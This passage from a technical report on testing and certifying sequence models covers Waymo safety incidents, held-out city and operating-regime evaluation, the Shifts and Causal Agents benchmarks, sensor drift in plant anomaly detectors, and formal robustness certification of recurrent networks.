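The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it was poorly prepared for a person crossing there. The rule that discarded her tracking history when her class label changed also contributed heavily to the failure. The NTSB account does not identify the path predictor as a learned sequence model, but a learned predictor would have the same problem if its tracker cut histories short in this way. A tester can check for this by taking recorded crossings, changing only the class labels from frame to frame, and comparing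 the forecasts with those for stable labels.

### School buses and a power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven on while its warning lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour to a 20 August update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. An older feature made the car move if it was impeding a bus, and after the update the software sometimes wrongly classified the car as impeding one.

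Waymo's update changed the predictions that the rest of the driving software received, so a rule that had caused no known problem before began to cause one, even though the buses and the road were the same. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It did not state in its notice whether the changed predictor was a sequence model, but the case shows why a developer should repeat driving tests after every update to the predictor, even one that improves the average forecast.

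Waymo installed a correction in all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the school bus violations under review happened after that date. NHTSA therefore opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

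At least one later incident involved a human error. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus. NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A test of the predictor alone would not have included the agent's answer.

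On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed some cars and added to congestion.

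Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as those at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals and says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

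The available evidence does not point to a sequence model here either. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and that he saw no apparent software failure in the cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that the fleet itself caused some of the congestion, citing images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the blocking or the backlog.

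Requesting help is a reasonable response to unfamiliar conditions, but a city-wide change can make every car request it at once. If each of the 829 cars requested help once every ten minutes, they would send about 83 requests a minute. Twenty agents, each taking 30 seconds per request, could answer only 40 a minute, so the queue would at first grow by about 43 requests a minute.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in Waymo cars: on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The report's description of the defect doesn't attribute it to a sequence model. It does show that a car can detect an unusual condition and still respond wrongly, so testers should score the response as well as the detection.

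### Holding out whole cities and operating regimes

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random share of its data. For a stream of measurements, this can produce test cases almost identical to the training cases. Neighbouring windows of 30 plant readings have 29 readings in common, and overlapping clips from the same drive contain the same cars. A random split also puts every city and season in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't measure how the model performs in new ones.

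To measure the effect of unfamiliar conditions, developers should hold out whole groups of data from training, such as all the data from one city, season, type of weather, set of sensors or operating regime (for example, one target level in a tank). With data from six cities, they can train six models, each without one city, and test each model on the city left out of its training. The results estimate how the final model, trained on all six, will perform in a seventh. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six cities, even if the data include a million scenes.

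Changing conditions one at a time helps separate their effects. For example, testing a driving model in its training city and in a new city, each in dry weather and in rain, shows whether the place, the weather or the combination increased the error. The tester should report the error and number of cases for each group, because an average over all groups can hide a bad result in a small one.

For the motion predictor in the example requirement, the last measurement has to be the rate of needless hard braking, with a limit of one event per 10,000 kilometres. If events occur independently, a developer needs about 30,000 kilometres without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is within the limit. To have the same assurance for each new city, the developer has to repeat this distance there, on the road or in a simulator whose drivers behave like local ones.

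### Results from Shifts and other datasets

*Shifts* (2021) includes a motion-prediction test in which locations and weather differ from training. Yandex's self-driving fleet recorded the 600,000 scenes in six places. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds to predict. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The researchers held out Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin for development, and Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor for the final evaluation. Both held-out sets include rain or snow.

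They tested two designs: BC, a simple recurrent network, and DIM, which models the probability of whole paths. They ran each as a single network and as an ensemble that combines the predictions of five separately trained networks. The errors below are average displacement errors (ADE) for the best candidate path.

| Predictor | Familiar conditions | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Increase | Increase in the development cities |
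|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 0.829 m | 1.084 m | 31% | 17% |
| BC, five networks | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | 31% | 16% |
| DIM, single | 0.759 m | 0.942 m | 24% | 9% |
| DIM, five networks | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | 26% | 9% |

A developer who looked only at the development cities would have expected at most about half the increase in error that occurred in the final test. Ensembles reduced the error everywhere but hardly changed the percentage increase. The results can't separate the effect of a new city from that of rain and snow, because the two changed together.

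An overall average can hide larger errors in unfamiliar conditions. The single BC network had an ADE of 0.880 metres on the whole evaluation set, only 6 per cent above its error in familiar conditions, because about four fifths of the scenes were familiar. The error at the end of the forecast grew more than the average error, from 1.73 metres in familiar conditions to 2.42 metres in the new cities.

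Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted several public datasets to a common format so that a predictor could be trained on one and tested on another. Models performed significantly worse when tested on a different dataset. Training on larger and more diverse data improved performance substantially and gave the best result then published on nuScenes. The drop between datasets may partly come from differences in tracking software and recording practices, which a carmaker that uses one kind of sensor everywhere would not face.

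A model can also estimate its own uncertainty and decline the most uncertain cases. To check the estimate, the tester removes cases in order, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error of the rest against the share removed. If the estimate is useful, the curve falls quickly. Suppose five forecasts have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.5 metres, an average of 0.8. Declining the worst forecast lowers the average to 0.375 metres, while declining the best one raises it to 0.95.

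*Shifts* summarises a related curve by the area under it. A smaller area is better, and it reflects both how accurate the forecasts are and how well the model recognises its bad ones. DIM had the lower error (about 56 against 65 for the BC ensemble) on a score that penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. But the BC ensemble had the smaller area, 10.57 against 14.32 for the single DIM network, because its uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes. Tseng, Lin and colleagues later reached an area of 8.637 with a design that included an attention layer (*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, 2021).

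The same uncertainty estimates could barely distinguish familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. Given one of each, the estimate was higher for the unfamiliar scene 49 to 53 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. An ordinary junction in Moscow may be as hard to predict as one in Tel Aviv. On the project's weather-forecasting task, the best estimates reached 80 to 84 per cent, so the driving result doesn't apply to every task. More recent work, including *Forecasting the Past* (2026), uses the Shifts scenes to test separate methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs while the car drives.

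To use the curve, the tester also needs a limit on how many cases the car may decline. If a remote team can handle only 1 per cent of scenes, the error after the car declines 20 per cent is irrelevant. The power cut suggests that the tester should calculate the share declined for a city's worst hour as well as for an average day.

### Removing road users who should not matter

Testers can create some unfamiliar scenes by editing existing recordings. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) took scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and deleted road users who had no influence on the self-driving car. The car would have driven the same way without them, so the correct forecast of its path stayed the same.

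Five people labelled each scene, and the researchers kept every road user whom at least one labeller considered relevant. On average, only 13 per cent of road users met this condition. The researchers deleted all the others and compared the errors of three predictors before and after. Since some forecasts improve and others get worse, they measured the average size of the change:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| e'_i - e_i \right|$$

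Here $e_i$ is the ADE of the best of six paths in scene $i$, and $e'_i$ is the same error after the deletion. If one scene's error rises from 0.4 to 0.7 metres and another's falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the average error stays the same but $\text{Abs}(\Delta)$ is 0.3 metres.

| Predictor | Error before | Error after | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (37.5%) |
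| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (26.8%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (25.7%) |

The average error rose by only 3 to 6 per cent, which would look harmless on a benchmark. In most scenes the change was no more than 0.1 metres, but in some it was more than a metre and in a few it was up to 8 metres. In one scene, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

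Not all of this change shows that the models relied on irrelevant road users, because deleting most of the traffic also makes a scene unusually empty. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Some forecasts also left the road after the deletion, which suggests that the models had used other cars to infer where it was possible to drive, even though they had a map. The labels can also miss indirect effects. In a queue of five cars, the labellers had to mark only the one directly ahead, although the first car's braking would eventually affect the others.

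Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819 in a version of MultiPath++ that forecasts all road users. More training data also reduced both. These tests cover only forecasts of the self-driving car's own path, so a developer would need new labels to run the same test on forecasts of other drivers.

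### Drifting sensors, repairs and new set points

Conditions in a plant change even if the model doesn't. A level sensor whose reading drifts up by one millimetre a week reads about 5 centimetres too high after a year. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the reading differs by 10 centimetres from the level implied by the flows. A leak that lowers the tank by 3 centimetres a minute would then have to lower it by 15 centimetres to trigger the alarm, which would take 5 minutes instead of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. An overfilling tank would trigger the alarm sooner, but harmless rises in the level would also trigger it more easily.

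Maintenance can reverse sensor drift or equipment wear in one step. When a technician recalibrates a sensor that reads 5 centimetres too high, the reading drops by that amount, and a detector trained on the drifted readings then predicts the wrong value. Replacing a worn pump has a similar effect on flows and pressures. The tester therefore needs the maintenance log and should treat the periods before and after each repair as separate groups.

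Holding out all data from one set point, the value that a controller tries to maintain, tests whether a detector has learned how the system's measurements relate to each other or only their usual values. If operators raise a tank's target from 2.0 to 2.5 metres, the level changes but its relation to the inflow and outflow does not. A detector that has learned this relation should not raise an alarm, while one that has learned only the usual level will.

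Changes like these may explain why four of the five detectors that Shi and colleagues tested on SWaT gave scores above their thresholds during most of its later normal operation. A few days of recordings can't provide a season to hold out from training, so plant owners have to collect at least a year of data from their own plant.

An owner can freeze the detector or retrain it regularly. A frozen detector gives the same output for the same readings, so earlier test results and certificates still describe it, but false alarms may increase as the plant ages. Retraining adapts the detector to the plant, but can also cause it to classify a slow leak or an intruder's contaminated readings as normal, and every new version needs testing again.

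The owner of a leak and attack detector can use a year of past data to compare leaving it unchanged with retraining it monthly. They train one version on January's data and run it unchanged from February to December. They retrain the other before each month, using only earlier data. For both versions, they count false alarms per week and the simulated leaks and attacks missed each month. The leaks should include slow ones that last through several retrainings, since a detector may catch every sudden leak but learn to treat a gradual one as normal.

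If a technician has logged a 5-centimetre recalibration of a sensor, an engineer can correct that one input without changing the network. If a new pump has changed several readings, the owner can retrain the network on data that an engineer has reviewed, then run the old and new detectors side by side before switching. Raising the alarm threshold is quicker, but it lets an intruder falsify readings by a larger amount without triggering an alarm.

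### Why resistance to attacks may not help in a new city

An attack test makes small changes to familiar inputs, while a new city can change many inputs by large amounts and also change the outcomes that follow from them. A predictor can improve on attack tests and get worse in new cities, or the reverse. The toy predictor from the first section forecasts a car's sideways position as $2x_2 - x_1$, which assumes the car keeps drifting at the same rate. A simpler predictor forecasts $x_2$ and ignores the drift.

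| | Continues the drift | Ignores the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the forecast if an attacker moves each position by 5 cm | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| Error where cars drift steadily by 5 cm per step | 0 cm | 5 cm |
| Error in a new city where they drift steadily by 30 cm per step | 0 cm | 30 cm |

The simpler predictor is three times less sensitive to the attack because it uses less of the input. In the new city, good forecasts depend on the information it leaves out.

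The attack tests on real predictors show a similar trade-off, though mostly on familiar data. On Apolloscape, FQA was less accurate than Trajectron++ on normal paths but more accurate under attack, and adversarial training made AgentFormer more robust but less accurate on normal data. RobustTraj lost much less accuracy, so the size of the loss isn't fixed. None of these results includes a held-out city, so they don't show how much accuracy a more robust predictor would lose in one.

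Training for natural variation may do equally little against an attacker. Removing stationary cars during training made MultiPath++ less dependent on its surroundings, but tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a forecast under attack depends mainly on the attacker's own path. A weaving car would therefore probably still mislead a predictor that has learned to ignore parked cars.

In a plant, making a detector resistant to attack can conflict directly with making it tolerant of ordinary changes in equipment. A lower alarm threshold makes it harder for an intruder to contaminate the detector's training data. But on a level sensor with a range of 5 metres, lowering the threshold from a fifth of the range to a twentieth reduces the tolerated error from 1 metre to 25 centimetres, so a sensor that drifts by 30 centimetres would cause constant false alarms. Checking sensors against one another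 also causes false alarms, because a worn pump breaks the expected agreement just as a false reading does. The owner should run the attack tests and the held-out tests on the same version of the detector, and repeat both whenever a threshold or the training data change.

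## Certifying a recurrent network by bounding its outputs

To show that a motion predictor meets the example requirement for every path, a developer needs a certificate, which is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the output beyond a stated limit. Many certificates for recurrent networks use bound propagation, in which software works through the network step by step and computes limits for each value that hold for all the allowed inputs. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach from networks without memory to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

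### Intervals through two steps

A recurrent network that classifies a sequence of two inputs computes

$$z_1 = W x_1 + U h_0 + b, \quad h_1 = \sigma(z_1), \quad z_2 = W x_2 + U h_1 + b, \quad h_2 = \sigma(z_2), \quad F = V h_2 + c$$

$F$ contains one score for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest. The activation function $\sigma$ may be tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose each input value can differ from its recorded value by up to $\varepsilon$, and the previous state lies within $r_{t-1}$ of a midpoint $m_{t-1}$. Then $z_t$ lies in the interval

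$$W x_t + U m_{t-1} + b \ \pm\ \left(|W|\,\varepsilon + |U|\,r_{t-1}\right)$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. Since $\sigma$ never decreases, applying it to both ends gives an interval for $h_t$, and the software moves on to the next step.

A toy detector reads one sensor and has two ReLU units, A and B. At each step, A's input is the new reading plus half of A's previous value, and B's input is A's previous value plus 0.08. Both units start at zero. After two steps, A's value is the score for "attack" and B's value is the score for "normal". The recorded readings are 0.025 and 0.20, and an intruder can change each by up to 0.065.

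The first reading, and therefore A's first input, can range from −0.04 to 0.09, so A's first value is between 0 and 0.09. At the second step, the attack score is between 0.135 and 0.31, and the normal score is between 0.08 and 0.17. These intervals overlap, so they don't prove that the detector always reports an attack. But they leave out a connection between the scores. The normal score reaches 0.17 only if A's first value is 0.09, and that value also raises the attack score to at least 0.18.

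### Straight lines above and below each activation

Straight lines preserve the connection, because they express each unit's output in terms of its input. For a ReLU unit whose input lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, use two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,z - \frac{l\,u}{u-l}$$

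With $l = -0.04$ and $u = 0.09$, both lines have a slope of 0.09/0.13 = 0.692. The lower line passes through zero, and the upper one has an intercept of 0.0036/0.13 = 0.028. If the interval doesn't contain zero, ReLU is a straight line there, so the bounds are exact.

The two lines are 0.028 apart everywhere, although the unit has only one true output for each input. This gap passes to the next step through the recurrent weights. A weight of 0.5 halves it to 0.014, while a weight of 1.1 raises it to 0.030. If the receiving unit's input range also crosses zero, say from −0.02 to 0.05, its lines multiply the incoming gap by their slope of 0.714 and add 0.014 of their own. With the weight of 1.1, the total gap is then 0.036.

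### The backward pass

The proof works backwards from the scores. In the toy detector, the attack score minus the normal score is

$$D = (x_2 + 0.5\,h_1) - (h_1 + 0.08) = x_2 - 0.5\,h_1 - 0.08$$

where $h_1$ is A's first value. A high $h_1$ lowers $D$, so a safe lower limit on $D$ has to use the upper line for $h_1$:

$$D \ \ge\ x_2 - 0.5\,(0.692\,x_1 + 0.028) - 0.08 \ \approx\ x_2 - 0.346\,x_1 - 0.094$$

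The right side has a minimum of 0.01, at $x_2 = 0.135$ and $x_1 = 0.09$. The attack score is therefore always higher, and the software can certify an input that it could not certify using intervals alone.

With many units, the software does the same with matrices. To compare the correct class $j$ with another class $i$, it starts from the weights $g = V_j - V_i$ on the final state. For each unit, it chooses the lower line if the weight is positive and the upper line if the weight is negative. If $\alpha_t$ holds the slopes of the chosen lines at step $t$, the result is

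$$F_j - F_i \ \ge\ p_1 \cdot x_1 + p_2 \cdot x_2 + q, \qquad p_2 = (g \odot \alpha_2)\,W, \qquad p_1 = \big((g \odot \alpha_2)\,U \odot \alpha_1\big)\,W$$

where $q$ collects all the constants. If each input value can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst case lowers the right side by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $p_1$ and $p_2$. A positive result for every wrong class certifies the input.

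Ryou and colleagues bound the difference between two scores in this way. Lin and Hong instead bound each score separately and require the lowest possible score of the correct class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class. This method is also valid, but it would have failed to certify the toy detector because it doesn't cancel what the two scores have in common.

The same method can bound a single number, such as the sideways position in a forecast. Bounding an anomaly score that averages squared residuals also requires straight lines above and below the square function. Ryou and colleagues derived such lines for speech processing, using a chord above the curve and a parallel tangent below it. For a residual between 0.1 and 0.3, these lines bound the square of 0.2 between 0.04 and 0.05.

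The last step can also use more realistic limits than a fixed $\varepsilon$. Suppose the final bound contains $x_2 - x_1$, for a sensor that recorded the same value twice. If each reading may move by up to 0.05, this difference can reach 0.10. If the plant's checks also reject any change of more than 0.01 per step, the difference can reach only 0.01. Limits on a sensor's rate of change and on acceleration along a straight road are linear, so standard optimisation software can find the worst case within them. The certification studies described below mostly use either equal bounds on every value or a limit on total change.

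### Why longer sequences are harder

Consider a single ReLU unit that is always active, so that $h_t = u\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, and suppose that each input can vary over an interval 0.1 wide. If the unit starts from a known state, the width of its own interval is

$$w_t = |u|\,w_{t-1} + 0.1 = 0.1 \times \frac{|u|^t - 1}{|u| - 1}$$

| Steps | Width with recurrent weight 0.9 | Width with recurrent weight 1.1 |
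|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116 |

The width of the bound approaches 1 when the weight is 0.9 but grows without limit when the weight is 1.1. With the larger weight, the bound is too wide to be useful at 50 steps, the length of a motion history in Argoverse 2.

These widths contain no slack, because this unit only multiplies and adds. An attacker who controlled every input could push the state to either end of its interval, so a better proof method couldn't narrow the interval. When a network also has units that cross zero, slack grows by the same rule. If every step added 0.028 of slack and passed all of it on, 20 steps would accumulate about 0.24 with a weight of 0.9 and 1.6 with a weight of 1.1. Training the network to keep its recurrent weights small makes it easier to certify, but old evidence then fades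 from its state sooner.

### Products inside an LSTM

An LSTM is harder to bound because its gates multiply one curved function by another. The output gate, for example, computes $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The bounds must be planes above and below this curved surface, and no single plane fits it well, such as when $x$ ranges from −2 to 2 and $y$ from −1 to 1.

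| | Gate nearly closed ($x = -2$) | Gate nearly open ($x = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| $y = -1$ | −0.09 | −0.67 |

On any plane, the values at one pair of opposite corners of a rectangle have the same sum as the values at the other pair. On this surface, one pair adds up to 0.58 and the other to −0.58. A plane that lies above the whole surface must therefore be at least 0.58 too high at one of the corners, while the surface's values span only 1.34. Each LSTM unit contains three such products at every step.

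*POPQORN* computed its bounds for these products by gradient search, which Ryou and colleagues found too slow for speech classifiers. Their method, PROVER, samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the plane with the smallest total distance to them. That plane might cut through the surface between the samples, so PROVER calculates the largest violation exactly and shifts the plane by that amount. It also computes several candidate planes for each product. Any weighted average of these planes is still a valid bound, so PROVER searches for the average that gives the best final comparison of scores.

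Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, argue that choosing the upper and lower planes separately loses precision. Their method, DeepPrism, chooses the planes together to keep both the volume and the surface area of the space between them small. They compared the two methods on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, with each image supplied as a short series of frames. Each pixel could change by up to 0.012, or about 3 of 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

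| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | PROVER certified | DeepPrism certified | Time, PROVER and DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% | 1.5 and 1.8 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49% | 68% | 3.0 and 3.6 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% | 4.6 and 5.3 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% | 5.5 and 6.2 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% | 2.7 and 3.0 s |

Going from four frames to seven cut the share of images that DeepPrism certified from 83 to 53 per cent. Wider networks were easier to certify but took longer. The study doesn't give units for its times, but they are probably seconds per image, since it counts an image as a failure after 120 seconds.

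Dividing each surface into smaller regions and combining their planes also helped. On the two-layer network, with changes of up to 0.014, using 16 regions instead of two raised the certified share from 68 to 96 per cent and the time from 12 to 39 seconds. On the seven-frame network, the certified share with 16 regions was only 32 per cent for changes of up to 0.014, and 3 per cent for changes of up to 0.020.

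DeepPrism's advantage over PROVER was much smaller on speech. On recordings of single spoken commands, DeepPrism certified 46 per cent of samples and PROVER certified 44 per cent when no change exceeded 1/100,000 of the recording's peak. At 1/10,000, both certified 3 per cent. The large gains on digits therefore may not carry over to a plant's sensor data.

### Splitting a unit to recover a certificate

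When the bounds are too loose, software can split the problem into cases. A ReLU unit whose input lies between −0.04 and 0.09 is either inactive, with an output of zero, or active, with an output equal to its input. Neither case needs two sloping lines to bound the output, so the slack from that unit disappears. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the certificate holds if the proof succeeds in both.

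Lin and Hong illustrate this with a two-step network. The figures for its scores are assumed, not measured:

| | Lowest score of the correct class | Highest score of any other class | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.18 | 0.21 | No |
| Unit active | 0.23 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Unit inactive | 0.27 | 0.17 | Yes |

In this example, a unit at the second step also crosses zero, but the proof succeeds without splitting it. Early units are usually better to split because their slack passes through more steps.

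Splitting each additional unit can double the number of cases, so splitting five units can produce 32. Lin and Hong therefore rank units by how much each contributes to the correct class's score, split only the top five, and allow at most 31 splits. The tanh function is still curved on each side of a split, so its bounds become tighter but not exact, and the software has to recompute them in each case.

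To test the method, they raised the permitted change in steps of 0.001 until ordinary bound propagation failed, then tried splitting at that level. They used 50 samples for each network. The table shows how many certificates were recovered by splitting in plain recurrent ReLU networks.

| Data | Steps | 16 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs cut into sequences | 8 | 24 of 43 | 25 of 50 |
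| Photographs cut into sequences | 32 | 18 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

These figures are not shares certified at one fixed size of change, so a recovery may mean that the proof now holds for a change only 0.001 larger than before. The limits also apply to the combined change at each step, whereas the DeepPrism tests limited each value separately. A combined change of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 values moves each by 0.01, so the sizes in the two studies aren't comparable.

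Splitting also worked on small LSTMs, but only on short sequences. On LSTMs with 32 units, it recovered 23 of 34 failed certificates for two-step sequences and 8 of 50 for seven-step sequences. It always took longer than ordinary bound propagation. Lin and Hong give running times only in charts, and report that tanh networks consistently took longer than ReLU networks.

They also kept samples that the network had misclassified. A certificate for such a sample proves only that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the perturbation set.

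### One limit on sensitivity for the whole network

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can magnify any change to its input. If a function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, then for any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$,

$$\lVert f(v_2) - f(v_1) \rVert_2 \ \le\ L\,\lVert v_2 - v_1 \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose $L$ is 2 and a sensor is wrong by 0.01 at each of 25 steps. The input change has a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.05$, so the output can change by at most 0.10. Unlike the certificates above, this limit applies to every input, and the developer computes it once instead of repeating the proof for each recording.

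*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes such a limit for plain recurrent networks. Its method, RNN-SDP, treats each time step as a layer and uses the fact that the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1 to search for the smallest limit $L$ that can be proved this way. The search is written as a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem for which software can reliably find the best solution.

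Their test resembles the water plant example. They trained 100 networks to predict the levels of three simulated tanks from the inflows, and computed limits for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To see how loose the limits were, they used a gradient search to find the pair of inputs whose difference the network magnified most. The certified limit was less than 1 per cent above the magnification found by the search for one step, and about 30 per cent above it for long sequences. Random testing with 10 million pairs of inputs found much lower sensitivity than the gradient search, and the gap was wider for longer sequences. A plant owner who relied on random noise tests would therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

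The limit also covers errors in the network's starting state. This matters for a controller that often restarts its model, because Hamelbeck and Schiffer found that sensitivity was highest over short sequences, before the influence of the starting state had faded. Restricting the inputs to their known range tightened the limit by only 1.1 per cent on average.

These results depend on stable training. The researchers penalised large recurrent weights and accepted a network only if its recurrent matrix could not lengthen any state vector, a condition that corresponds to the 0.9 column in the table of widths. They don't report the number of hidden units or the running time.

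A Lipschitz bound becomes uninformative when an intruder can change readings by large amounts. If the intruder moves three sensors by half their range for 30 readings, the input changes by a length of $0.5 \times \sqrt{90} \approx 4.7$. With $L = 2$, the bound guarantees only that the output changes by at most 9.5, which is far more than the full range of a scaled tank level.

### Battery charge and engine life

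*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) applied certification to two industrial tasks, estimating a battery's charge and estimating a jet engine's remaining life. The networks are convolutional, not recurrent, but they take windows of 30 time steps as input, like those a plant detector uses.

The method represents the possible values in each layer by a star set, which has a centre and several directions, with linear limits on how far values can move along them. If two readings start at 0.5 and always move in opposite directions by up to 0.1, a star set needs only one direction. An interval for each reading would wrongly include the case where both rise to 0.6. Multiplying a star set by a matrix gives another star set without loss, so only the activation functions introduce approximation error.

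For the battery, an estimate passed if every possible output lay within 5 per cent of the true charge. The researchers tested 100 consecutive windows from a battery at −10 °C, although the network was trained on data recorded at 25 °C.

| Noise in all 30 readings of each window | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, one input | 100% | 21 s |
| 1%, all five inputs | 100% | 36 s |
| 2.5%, all five inputs | 0% | 59 s |
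| 5%, all five inputs | 0% | 92 s |

The certified share dropped from 100 per cent to zero as noise rose from 1 to 2.5 per cent, so a test at a single noise level could be very misleading. The shares were the same when only the last reading was noisy, but each proof took less than a second. Pal and colleagues suggest that the estimates depended mostly on the last reading.

At 36 seconds per window, certifying one day of readings taken every second would take 36 days on the same machine. An engineer could use the method to check selected recordings before deployment, but not to certify each alarm decision as it happens.

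For the engine, the method certified at most 13 per cent of estimates, a figure that reflects the network's accuracy at least as much as its robustness. An estimate passed only if it stayed within 10 of the engine's true remaining life, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network followed the true values poorly. When they disturbed only the last reading, the share stayed at 13 per cent at every noise level they tried. They give those levels as 0.1 to 1 per cent in the text but 1 to 5 per cent in the results. They left out the test with noise in every sensor at every step because it took too long to compute.

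### Transformers

Transformers pose a different problem, because the attention weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input. Suppose a model attends to two earlier steps with weights that can each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value at both steps is 1. The weights always add to 1, so the output is always 1, but bounding each weight separately gives an output range of 0.6 to 1.4. In a transformer, this looseness in the bounds builds up over layers instead of over time steps.

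Ryou and colleagues expect that their plane-fitting method could easily be extended to transformers, but they give no results for one. None of the other studies in this section certified a transformer either, so the results here don't apply to transformer predictors such as SHARP. A developer who used one would need a separate demonstration that certification works at its size.

### How far certified models are from models in use

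| Method | Study | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | Ryou and colleagues | LSTMs, up to 4 layers of 256 units | 14–86% certified in the digit tests by Lin and colleagues | 1.5–5.5 s |
| DeepPrism | Lin and colleagues | LSTMs, 4–7 frames for digits, 1–3 layers of 32–128 units | 53–93% certified on digits | 1.8–6.2 s |
| RNN-SDP | Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Plain networks, 1–100 steps | Limit from under 1% to about 30% above the search result | Not reported |
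| Splitting | Lin and Hong | Plain networks, 8–45 steps, 16–128 units; LSTMs, 1–7 steps, 4–32 units | 0–38 certificates recovered per 50 samples | Charts only |
| Star sets | Pal and colleagues | Convolutional networks, 30 steps | 0–100% certified | 0.7–108 s |

None of these studies certified a motion predictor for a car or an anomaly detector for a plant, but the detector is closer to what they covered. A detector that reads windows of 30 measurements takes inputs about as long as those of some of the certified networks, and PROVER's largest test, on data from motion sensors, used a network of 1,024 LSTM units. A predictor that combines a map with 50 positions for each of 64 road users is much less similar to the certified networks.

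The size of the permitted change is a bigger obstacle for the plant. On a level sensor with a range of 5 metres, a change of 0.012 is 6 centimetres, while the intruder in the example requirement may report any level that passes the plant's checks. The intruder controls only three sensors, which makes the proof easier, but none of the studies tested such large changes on a small group of sensors. Statistical certificates, which combine a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input, avoid calculating bounds inside the network and so suit larger models. All of these proofs treat the input sequence as given, so they don't cover a loop in which the output affects later inputs, which requires guarantees over repeated control steps.

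A certifier can fail on an input where the model is robust, because the bounds are too loose or the software runs out of time. Lin and Hong say that a failed proof with their method means only that the bounds and the allowed number of splits were insufficient. Running an attack on the same inputs narrows the uncertainty. If a certificate covers 55 of 100 inputs and an attack succeeds on 20 others, the model is robust on between 55 and 80 of the 100. The remaining 25 are undecided, and the safety case should report them separately from passes and failures.

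## Certifying by adding noise and sampling

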